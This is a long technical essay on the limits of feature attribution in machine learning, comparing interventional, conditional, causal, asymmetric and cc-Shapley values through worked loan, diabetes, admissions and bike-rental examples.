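Integrated gradients with zero as the reference give the same result as the interventional Shapley values. LIME's weights are roughly proportional to the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the heatmaps of horse photographs, also assigns attribution to suppressors. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature between cases and measures how much the model's error grows, does too.

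The method in the last row avoids the problem because it accounts for the correlation between the features. When X₂ is higher, X₁ tends to be higher too, which raises the output, but X₂'s own negative weight lowers the output by the same amount. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that gave X₂ an attribution of exactly zero, all of which use the correlations in the data. One averages the output over cases with the same value of X₂ and checks whether that average changes with X₂.

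These results assume two features, normally distributed noise and the best possible linear model. One counterexample proves that a method lacks the property, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on artificial 64-pixel images. The signal was in the two left corners and an unrelated pattern was in the two upper corners, so a model could use the upper right corner to remove that pattern from the upper left. Many methods highlighted the upper right corner even when the classifier was almost perfect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of related and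 unrelated pixels, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while the covariance method came close to 1. The researchers designed the images to contain suppressors, and they say the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

Faithfulness tests that remove the highest-ranked features, like the one used for FastSHAP, don't detect this problem. In Example A, removing X₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%, so a method passes the test by giving X₂ a large attribution.

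### What would a doctor or an auditor conclude?

Wilming and colleagues describe a marker for a disease whose normal level differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. A model that subtracts the normal level for each sex makes better diagnoses, so sex can receive a large attribution. A clinician who sees this may wrongly think that one sex is more prone to the disease. Another clinician may know that it isn't and wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy.

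*Feature salience* (2026) considers an image watermark that has no connection to the class but helps the model remove unwanted variation. The watermark may receive a large attribution, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but unlike the tag, it isn't a shortcut. An engineer can't tell the two cases apart from attributions alone. If the engineer makes the second mistake, treating the watermark as a shortcut and training the model to ignore it, the model may get worse.

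The hardest case for an auditor is a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose an employer's entrance test gives men ten points more than equally capable women. A model trained to predict performance at work might add ten points for women. An auditor who sees the attribution for sex could suspect discrimination and have the feature removed, and the model would then favour men by ten points.

The same ten points could come from records in which managers rated women higher for the same work. The model's formula and its interventional Shapley values would be identical, but the model would now be passing on the managers' bias. Haufe and colleagues argue that an auditor has to find out which role the attribute plays in the data. Here, comparing men's and women's average ratings would help. If the averages are the same, the ten points are correcting the test. If women's average is higher, the model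 may be reproducing a difference in the records, and the auditor would still have to find out whether that difference was fair.

### True to the model or true to the data?

In Example A, however, the attribution for X₂ describes the model correctly, because the formula contains X₂ and changing X₂ alone changes the output. An attribution of zero would hide this from an engineer who wanted to know whether the company could stop collecting X₂. On this view, the error is to read the attribution as a fact about the outcome.

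In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend interventional Shapley values for questions about a particular model and conditional Shapley values for questions about the world. Researchers still use this distinction, for example in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

For the first purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The test confirms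 that interventional values describe the model, but it can't show whether an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

For the second purpose, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to rely on one gene from a correlated group rather than the others. Conditional values divided the attribution among the whole group, and ranking the genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values did.

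But conditional values are not true to the data in the sense that Haufe and colleagues require. In the table above, the conditional value for X₂ is smaller than the interventional one but still not zero. Conditional values can also credit a feature that the model doesn't contain, as Chen and colleagues found with body mass index in a mortality model that used waist size and three other features. That can help an auditor find a stand-in for a protected attribute, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what the formula contains.

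Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that the problem remains even without a trained model. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

With a noise standard deviation of 10, a reading of 129 almost certainly means diabetes if the patient ate 10 grams of carbohydrates, and almost certainly means no diabetes if the patient ate 110. Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values directly from the probability of diabetes given the features, and large amounts of carbohydrates received negative values. These values reflect the fact that a high reading is less worrying after a big breakfast. They don't describe the effect of breakfast on the disease.

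An attribution that accurately reflects a model can show which inputs affect the model's calculation, and Wilming and colleagues accept that this may be useful for debugging. It is also the relevant evidence if a law forbids using sex as an input for any purpose. But it can't show that a feature is related to the outcome, or that changing the feature would change the outcome.

If a method has the statistical association property, we can conclude that a feature it highlights is informative about the outcome on its own. The copyright tag was informative in this sense because it was more common in pictures of horses. But the property doesn't guarantee that the relationship is meaningful, or even that the model uses the feature. A method could ignore the model altogether, highlight every feature that correlates with the outcome, and still have the property.

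The property is also too strict for some interactions. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. The machine then fails half the time whether a given valve is open or closed, so neither valve alone is associated with failure. A method with the property therefore can't credit either valve, although together they determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe give a similar example and conclude that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

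A method can report these effects separately instead of combining them into a single number. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) splits a feature's importance into what it contributes alone, what it contributes through interactions, and what it gains or loses because it is correlated with other features. In Example B, if Y and X₂ are normally distributed with equal variance, X₁ alone explains half of the variance in Y, and adding X₂ explains the rest. The split would assign X₂ zero alone, zero through interactions and one half through its correlation with X₁. A reader could see that X₂ matters only in combination with another feature. But the method measures importance across a whole dataset, so it can't explain an individual patient's score.

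### Attempts to avoid these attributions

The covariance method in the table dates from 2014 and works for linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended it to additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. Many people consider such models interpretable because they can look at each curve, but the paper shows that the curves can assign importance to suppressors too. Its method, PatternGAM, instead examines how each feature on its own relates to the prediction target.

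PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) present in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, does something similar for individual predictions of any model. It starts with a simple linear model of the kind LIME fits around one case. It then applies the linear model to real training cases, gives more weight to those near the case in question, and measures how each feature varies with the result:

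aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here ỹ is the linear model's output, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores stable when there are few nearby cases. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true outcome so that the explanation still describes the model.

The first test of PatternLocal used an artificial task with three features, in which the third only helped to remove noise from the other two. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients all assigned importance to the third feature, while PatternLocal's score for it was close to zero. The proof that this score is exactly zero uses correlations from the whole dataset, but these are generally weaker in a small neighbourhood. The first two features determine the outcome only in combination, like the valves, so neither is associated with it alone. PatternLocal still assigns them importance, which is sensible but means that it doesn't strictly have the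 statistical association property.

The main test used images of simple shapes on a noisy background. In some images, the noise was smoothed so that neighbouring pixels were correlated and the background could act as a suppressor. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the harder tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate in smoothed noise, two edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters mark outlines in an image and don't use the model, so a method can score well on this benchmark without describing what the model computes. In the paper's examples of brain scans with artificial lesions, the filters failed, and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

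These results are probably better than a user could expect in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known correct answer, which a hospital or bank wouldn't have. Haufe also helped to develop both benchmarks and the definition of importance they use. PatternLocal needs enough representative training data near each case, which may be hard to obtain if the records are private or the case is unusual. It also assumes that each feature means roughly the same thing in every case. That is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but not for holiday photographs, where the same pixel may show a face in one and the sky in another.

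## Does an attribution say what would happen if the feature changed?

The refused loan applicant learns that her income lowered her score by 15 points, and she will probably take that as advice to earn more. But she could be asking three different questions about a higher income. The first is how her score would change if a clerk typed a higher income into her application and left the rest alone. The second is how it would change if her income really rose, which would probably change other entries too. The third is whether she would be more likely to repay, which is what the score is supposed to predict.

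The answers can differ even for a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose every applicant's card spending X₂ is half her income X₁, and her repayment Y depends only on her income. With repayment on a suitable scale:

X₂ = 0.5 × X₁

Y = X₁

The bank's model is f = 2 × X₂. It ignores income, but it predicts every repayment exactly, because twice the spending equals the income. The table shows the effect of raising one feature by one unit:

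| Change | Model's output | Actual repayment |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk types in a higher income | 0 | 0 |
| A clerk types in higher spending | +2 | 0 |
| The applicant earns more | +1 | +1 |
| The applicant spends more out of the same income | +2 | 0 |

Typing in a higher income doesn't change the score because the formula doesn't contain income. A real pay rise increases the score because the applicant spends half of it, and spending is an input to the model. If she instead spends more by the full amount of that rise without earning more, her score increases twice as much, but she repays no more than before. If applicants learned this and spent more to raise their scores, the model would stop predicting repayment.

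The bank could just as easily have ended up with the model f = X₁, or with any mixture of the two:

f = a × X₁ + 2 × (1 − a) × X₂

All of these models predict perfectly, whatever the value of a. Raising the income input by one unit changes the output by a, which depends on the model that training happened to produce. A real pay rise of one unit changes the output by 1 in every model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of the others. In the loan example, a faithful ranking puts spending first for one model and income first for another, so it can change when the bank retrains. Ranking the two features as tied would be stable but incomplete, because it would leave their order open.

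### Observing a value and setting it

Researchers who study causation write "do" for a change that somebody makes, as opposed to one that they merely observe. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose the average income in the loan example is 40. Then:

E[Y | X₂ = 30] = 60

E[Y | do(X₂ = 30)] = 40

The first line is the average repayment of applicants who spend 30. They all earn 60, so they repay 60. The second line is the average repayment if someone made every applicant spend 30 and left their incomes alone. Repayment depends only on income, so the average stays at 40.

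The gap can also come from a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the example of ice cream sales and drownings in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. Both rise in hot weather, so a model can predict drownings from ice cream sales. Entering a higher sales figure raises the prediction, but selling less ice cream wouldn't prevent drownings.

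If several features influence an outcome and share a hidden common cause, researchers can sometimes work out the effect of setting one of them from ordinary records. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the calculation for three features that together screen off the common cause:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = average of E[Y | x₁, X₂, X₃] over the X₂ and X₃ of all cases

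To find what setting X₁ does, one averages over all cases, because setting X₁ doesn't change anybody's X₂ or X₃. One would average over only the people with X₁ = x₁ to find what those people are like. Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ in the same way in how they fill in the hidden features.

### The case for interventional Shapley values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the computer. A person's income affects their spending, and the two may have common causes. The entered numbers affect only the model's output, not one another. Because the software can set one input without changing the others, it should draw the others from all cases. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

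Their example is a model f = x₁ with a second feature, X₂, that always has the same value as X₁. Both are 0 or 1, equally often. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the attributions must sum to ½. Under the conditional version, revealing either feature also reveals the other. The first feature revealed moves the expected output from ½ to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ¼ when averaged over both orders. Under the interventional version, revealing X₂ never changes the expected output, so X₁ gets ½ and X₂ gets 0.

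The original SHAP paper, by Lundberg and Lee, defined SHAP values conditionally. Because these were hard to compute, the software approximated them with interventional values. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by making it match its definition more closely.

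Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed. Suppose an applicant in the spending example earns 30 and spends 15, so the model's output is 30, against an average of 40. Her Shapley values are:

| | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −10 |
| Conditional | −5 | −5 |

Rozenfeld shows that, for two features, the conditional values are the average of the values under two causal assumptions. The full −10 should be attributed to income if income drives spending, and to spending if spending drives income. The conditional values weight both assumptions equally, although only the first is true.

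That is a good reason not to read conditional values as causes. The interventional values are no better as advice to her, because they assign everything to spending, which has no effect on repayment, and nothing to income, which determines it. Janzing and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they note that the output they mean is the computer system's, not a fact about the outside world. But the name "interventional" makes it easy to mistake these values for effects in the outside world.

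### Applicants who could not exist

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. To compute interventional values, the software must run the model on combinations of features that may never occur. In the spending example, it combines one applicant's income with another's spending, even though spending is always half of income. Rozenfeld, who defends the interventional version, gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. Kumar and colleagues consider a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. In almost every combination the software creates, the third feature will not equal that product.

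The training data does not show what the model should output for such cases. Two models can agree on every real applicant and still have different interventional values because they differ on impossible ones, as the mixtures of income and spending do. Dishonest developers can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

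Rozenfeld sees this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which engineers can at least partly fix. That seems right if unusual combinations are rare, but more data will never include combinations that are impossible.

The conditional version avoids impossible applicants but has other costs. It requires the software to model how the features depend on one another, and the results change when someone adds a redundant feature. In the earlier example, income got −15 because it moved the score by −10 when it came before debt and by −20 when it came after. Now suppose the bank records debt a second time, in another currency. Under the conditional version, revealing either debt figure reveals both. Income comes before both figures in only a third of the orders instead of half, so its value becomes:

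(1/3) × (−10) + (2/3) × (−20) = −16.7

Each debt figure gets about −4.2, for a total of −8.3 instead of −10. Debt now seems to matter less, even though the model's output is the same for every real applicant. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could differ in the same way, depending on whether the auditors counted a stand-in for a protected attribute as a separate feature.

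### A positive attribution is not a slope

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply to both versions. One concerns a model with a single feature:

f = 2 − (x − 1)²

If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so her feature has a Shapley value of +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it, though she might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would help her even more.

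They also consider models that multiply their features together. If the features are independent and each averages zero, they all get the same Shapley value, whatever their sizes. For example, if two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of ½. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

A Shapley value compares the applicant with a reference, such as the average applicant, but the effect of a small change to her application depends on the model's shape near that application. She can infer this effect from the Shapley value only if something restricts the model's shape between the reference and her application. In a linear model, for example, the output changes at the same rate everywhere, so an applicant with a below-average income and a negative interventional Shapley value for income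 can correctly infer that a higher income would raise her score.

### What can someone infer from the attribution alone?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that an attribution reveals little when nothing restricts the model's shape. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution is the same as it would be for that feature's function alone.

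The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes she is asking about. A single training record outside the range is enough.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration near the applicant, and to follow straight lines with bends further away. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy this.

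Here is a small case to show why the theorem holds. Half of the past applicants earned 20 and half earned 60. The new applicant earns 40, and the bank uses one of three models that depend only on income. Between the incomes in the table, the scores follow straight lines:

| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 60 |
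| Model C | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The applicant scores 50 with each model and the average past applicant scores 60, so a complete method assigns −10 to her income in all three cases. She can't tell from the attribution which model she is dealing with, yet entering a slightly higher income would raise her score with model A, lower it with model B and leave it unchanged with model C.

The general proof likewise fixes any behaviour near the applicant, then changes the model's behaviour further away until the average produces any chosen attribution. Linearity extends this to models with more features. The construction also works in the other direction, so two models can behave identically near the applicant and have very different attributions.

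Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test. Someone looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Specificity is the probability of recognising a rising model that the test can guarantee for every such model. Sensitivity is the same for falling models. The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

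The two can therefore never add up to more than 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves, with 0.5 for each. This limit holds however the person uses the attribution, and whether the question is about direction or about whether the model responds to the feature at all. An engineer who suspects a shortcut is asking the second question.

Complete and linear attribution methods exist, but the theorem limits what people can learn from them. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it does reveal whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

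### How much does this matter in practice?

The guarantee has to hold for every model of a given type, including models that no bank would train. Attributions may be more reliable for real models, so the theorem alone doesn't show that they usually mislead. The theorem as worded also doesn't cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps instead of along continuous lines. But a tree could follow each of the table's three patterns in steps, and the attributions would still be equal.

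Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance in a very simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x, where a is random and n is fixed. Under their conditions, at least a quarter of the time, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 did not match the direction in which the output was moving.

They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases. To find the correct answer, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and watched the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing.

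The results for direction may partly reflect how the researchers read the attributions. They took a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, that rule fails for cases below the average, where a feature that raises the output gets a negative attribution. A more careful reader would consider which side of the reference the case was on. This may also be why integrated gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its average, since no case lies below the minimum. The rule is still a fair imitation of what people do, as Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions to decide which features to adjust.

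*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for a language model's internal features with the measured effects of intervening on those features. In one part of the study, three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none matched the measured effects well. Methods that give similar rankings may therefore share the same error.

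*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' result is not very surprising, since one would expect a list of scores to fail on a complicated function. It proves that attributions also fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. The bank could score income and spending as a pair, which might help. But the three models in the table each have only one feature, so there is nothing to group.

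### Asking the model directly

To answer a question about the model's own behaviour, one can change the input and run the model again. If the applicant wants to know what her score would be with an income of 45 and everything else the same, one more evaluation gives the exact answer. KernelSHAP needed 210,800 evaluations for the bank's 30-feature model, and its attributions wouldn't have given her that score.

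A broader question takes more evaluations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output responds to a feature anywhere within a range of width δ. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values in the range and reporting a response if the output moves. If the model ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting it is at least:

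1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The test works because an output that can't change abruptly can't have a large response confined to a very narrow range of inputs. If the score changes by at most one point per $1,000 of income, and the engineer is looking for a one-point response within a $10,000 range, eleven evaluations give a 91% chance of finding it.

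The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a response more than 90% of the time, if L is 1 and the engineer is looking for a 1% change in output after a 5% change in the pixels. At the bank's 10 microseconds per evaluation, that would take 0.2 seconds. Testing a watermark of a thousand pixels would be infeasible without some further assumption about the model.

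The guarantee also depends on knowing L, which engineers often don't. Decision trees have no such limit, because their output can jump at any threshold. But an engineer can read all the income thresholds from the tree model and try one value between each neighbouring pair, which covers every output the model can give this applicant when only income changes.

### From the model to the world

Even a direct query only shows what happens when a clerk retypes the application. Cheng and colleagues worked out when this also reveals a cause in the world. They define the average effect of a feature with two possible values as:

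average of [ f(Xᵢ = 1, other features unchanged) − f(Xᵢ = 0, other features unchanged) ]

They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- The data include every variable in the system that produces the outcome.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
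- The patterns of dependence in the data match the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which.

The spending example violates the last condition because spending is an exact function of income, so the two can't be separated in the data. If spending also varied for other reasons, the most accurate model would be f = X₁. Entering a different value for spending would then leave the output unchanged, and entering a different value for income would change it by 1, which matches the real causes.

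If the bank didn't record income, the model would have to rely on spending again. Cheng and colleagues would call spending a proxy here, meaning an observed effect of an unmeasured cause. They accept a proxy as a substitute when the aim is to check whether a model has picked up the right mechanism. But it can't guide an applicant who wants advice, because spending more won't help her repay.

Missing variables can also make the model respond to features that are neither causes nor proxies. Suppose spending depends on local prices as well as income. A model without income would use local prices, a suppressor variable, to correct the spending figure, so editing the prices entered would change the output even if local prices had nothing to do with repayment. Checking whether a feature is independent of the outcome can detect such cases, as Cheng and colleagues show. The check misses other false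 results, though Cheng and colleagues report that these were rare in their experiments. They advise against any causal reading if an important cause is missing and no feature is a proxy for it.

The second condition is often the hardest to meet in medicine, because many measurements are effects of the disease. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, a high glucose reading is a good reason to suspect diabetes because the disease raises glucose. Entering a lower reading would reduce the predicted risk, but temporarily lowering a patient's glucose with a drug would not cure the diabetes.

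Even when all four conditions hold, changing a feature in real life can affect the outcome when the model's response to that feature is zero. Suppose income affects repayment only by allowing people to save. A model that includes both income and savings needs only savings to predict repayment, so editing the income entry doesn't change the prediction. This agrees with the theorem, since income isn't a direct cause. But a pay rise would still help the applicant repay by allowing her to save more.

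Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested this kind of problem on simulated data with known causes. Random forests and neural networks gave low importance to some variables that were strongly correlated with the outcome and central to causing it. The problem comes from predicting the outcome when all the other features are already known, so more flexible models didn't solve it. Vowels warns that researchers in psychology, genetics and epidemiology, including Vowels, have used such scores to look for important variables. A researcher who relies on the scores could discard an important risk factor.

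### "55% of the decision"

Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study by Liu and colleagues of which patients could safely join cancer trials. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how each eligibility rule affected the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death with and without the treatment. They concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the ratio.

A Shapley value can be zero because opposite effects cancel. Suppose a trial has two rules, and the first raises the hazard ratio by 0.05 when it applies alone but lowers it by 0.05 when the second is already in place. The first rule's Shapley value is then zero, but if the trial's designers drop it and keep the second, the ratio rises by 0.05. This doesn't show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any rule, but the safer check is to drop the rule and recalculate the ratio.

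Percentages are even easier to misread. The firm in Bhatt and colleagues' study that worked with lenders turned Shapley values into shares of the total, ignoring their signs, and reported each sign separately. An explanation would read something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", followed by a note that age correlated positively with the predicted outcome. The lenders' support staff could use these explanations, but applicants did not yet see them.

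For the refused applicant, with −15 for income and −10 for debt, the shares would be 60% and 40%. The bank approves applicants who score at least 60. If it replaced her income with those of past applicants and kept her debt, her average score would be 65. If it replaced her debt and kept her income, the average would be 60. Either average is high enough for approval, though she might think from the shares that fixing her income would solve 60% of her problem.

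The remark about correlation is also wrong, because a positive Shapley value for age doesn't mean that scores generally rise with age, as the model that peaks at x = 1 shows. The percentage also omits the reference group used for comparison. A 30-year-old's age might account for 55% of the total when the bank compares her with all past applicants, but none of it when the bank compares her with other 30-year-olds.

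## Can causal knowledge be built into explanations?

Interventional Shapley values leave out that people who earn more usually spend more. A bank that knows this can include it in the calculation. Take an applicant who earns 50 and spends 25, where the averages are 40 and 20. The bank's model still doubles the spending figure, so its output for her is 50, against an average of 40, and the attributions must sum to the difference of 10.

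### Letting the hidden features respond

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, fill in the hidden features with what would happen if someone set the visible ones. In the notation for interventions:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here X_S stands for the features in S and x_S for the applicant's values. If income drives spending, setting income to 50 raises spending to 25, and the model's output becomes 50. If spending drives income instead, perhaps because heavy spenders take on extra work, setting income to 50 leaves spending at its average of 20.

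| Visible features | Interventional | Causal, income drives spending | Causal, spending drives income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Spending | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The interventional version assigns 0 points to income and 10 to spending. If income drives spending, whichever feature comes first moves the score from 40 to 50 and the other adds nothing, so the causal version assigns 5 points to each. If spending drives income instead, the causal version assigns 0 to income and 10 to spending. The data, the model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so whether income gets any credit depends only on the assumed causal graph.

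Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct part, from changing the feature itself, and an indirect part, from the response of the other features. When income drives spending, income's contribution of 5 is entirely indirect and spending's 5 is entirely direct. The applicant could learn from this that her income affects her score even though the formula doesn't contain it. Interventional values wouldn't show her this because they have no indirect part.

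She still couldn't read the 5 as the effect of a pay rise. Raising her income from 40 to 50 would raise her score by 10, because her spending would rise too. The causal Shapley value is half of that because it averages over both orders, and income adds nothing in the order where spending is already fixed. The value also describes her score, not her repayment, so spending gets 5 even though spending more out of the same income wouldn't help her repay.

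Heskes and colleagues tried the method on real data by training a boosted-tree model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They assumed that the season affects the weather. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees and with similar predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in almost the same way. The causal values also assigned some of the effect to the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. Nobody knows the correct attributions for these days, though many people would probably prefer the causal explanation. Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to find out whether practitioners benefit.

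### Revealing causes before their effects

A bank can also keep conditional Shapley values but restrict the orders in which it reveals the features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If income is revealed first, the score moves from 40 to 50 and spending then adds nothing, so income gets 10 and spending gets 0. This time income's attribution matches the effect of the pay rise.

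The method drops one of Shapley's four conditions, which requires interchangeable features to get equal scores. Frye and colleagues consider that condition too strict when one feature is known to determine another.

The order of the features can't express every causal relationship, however. If income and spending merely share a hidden common cause, neither comes before the other, so the method averages over both orders and gives 5 to each. But setting income would not change spending in that case. The table compares the methods for four possible relationships, with the attribution for income first and the one for spending second:

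| Relationship | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income drives spending | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Spending drives income | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| Each drives the other | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Adding an arrow to the causal graph can change asymmetric values a great deal, even if the arrow represents no effect. The machine described earlier fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open. When it fails, each valve normally gets ¼. If an engineer declares that the first valve comes before the second, the first gets 0 and the second ½, even if the valves are independent. Heskes and colleagues give this calculation as a reason to prefer their own method unless there is a clear order in time.

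Frye and colleagues tested their method on census records, with a neural network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. They then averaged the attributions over the dataset, which divides the model's accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They could not check this result, because the correct attributions were not known.

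An auditor might want to reveal the features in the opposite order. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which women more often applied to a competitive department. In one version, that was the only reason fewer women got in. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that weren't in the records. The researchers revealed the department first, then measured what gender added. Gender's contribution was about zero in the first version and clearly positive in the second. The researchers knew the correct answer because they had built the simulation. They also relied on the judgement that choice of department is a fair reason for a difference in admissions, and a causal graph can't settle whether it is.

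### Observing one feature and setting the others

Causal and asymmetric values, as their inventors define them, explain a model's output. Martin and Haufe wanted to explain the outcome itself without giving credit to suppressor variables. Their cc-Shapley values ("cc" stands for causal context) treat the feature under study differently from the rest. They replace the bracket in the Shapley formula with:

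E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The calculation treats feature j as observed but sets the values of the features in S. In the diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a big breakfast look protective. Setting the glucose value breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast carries no information about the disease and gets a value of exactly zero. Glucose remains important, and the calculation still uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph gets a value of zero.

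Causal Shapley values don't solve this problem. Martin and Haufe computed them for the same example and found that large breakfasts still got negative values. These values describe the model correctly, because a larger breakfast does lower its estimate when the glucose reading is fixed. Some other causal methods give zero to both features, because they count only causes of the outcome and neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes. Asymmetric Shapley values get the example right if breakfast comes first. But if diabetes raised glucose and glucose raised a second marker, asymmetric values would give the marker zero, even though it would be informative on its own.

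In the loan example, the cc-Shapley values are 10 for income and 5 for spending. Income predicts an extra 10 of repayment whether or not someone has set spending. Spending predicts an extra 10 on its own but nothing extra once someone has set income, so its average is 5. The values total 15, although the applicant's expected repayment is only 10 above average. Martin and Haufe accept that their values need not add up to this difference. Spending has a positive value because it is evidence of her income, so these values aren't advice either.

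Most of the tests used artificial data. In one, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes under ordinary Shapley values but to raise it under cc-Shapley values. The researchers had written the equations behind the data, so they knew that it raised the risk. Their only real dataset recorded the levels of eight proteins, for which a causal graph already existed. For two of the proteins, cc-Shapley values matched each protein's own relationship to the target better than ordinary values did. The method should produce this result, but the true attributions are unknown.

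### Where does the graph come from?

Users can compute causal Shapley values without a complete causal graph by sorting the features into groups, putting the groups in causal order, and specifying for each group whether its features share a hidden cause or influence one another. In the bike example, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The *shapr* package (2025) computes causal and asymmetric values from this kind of input.

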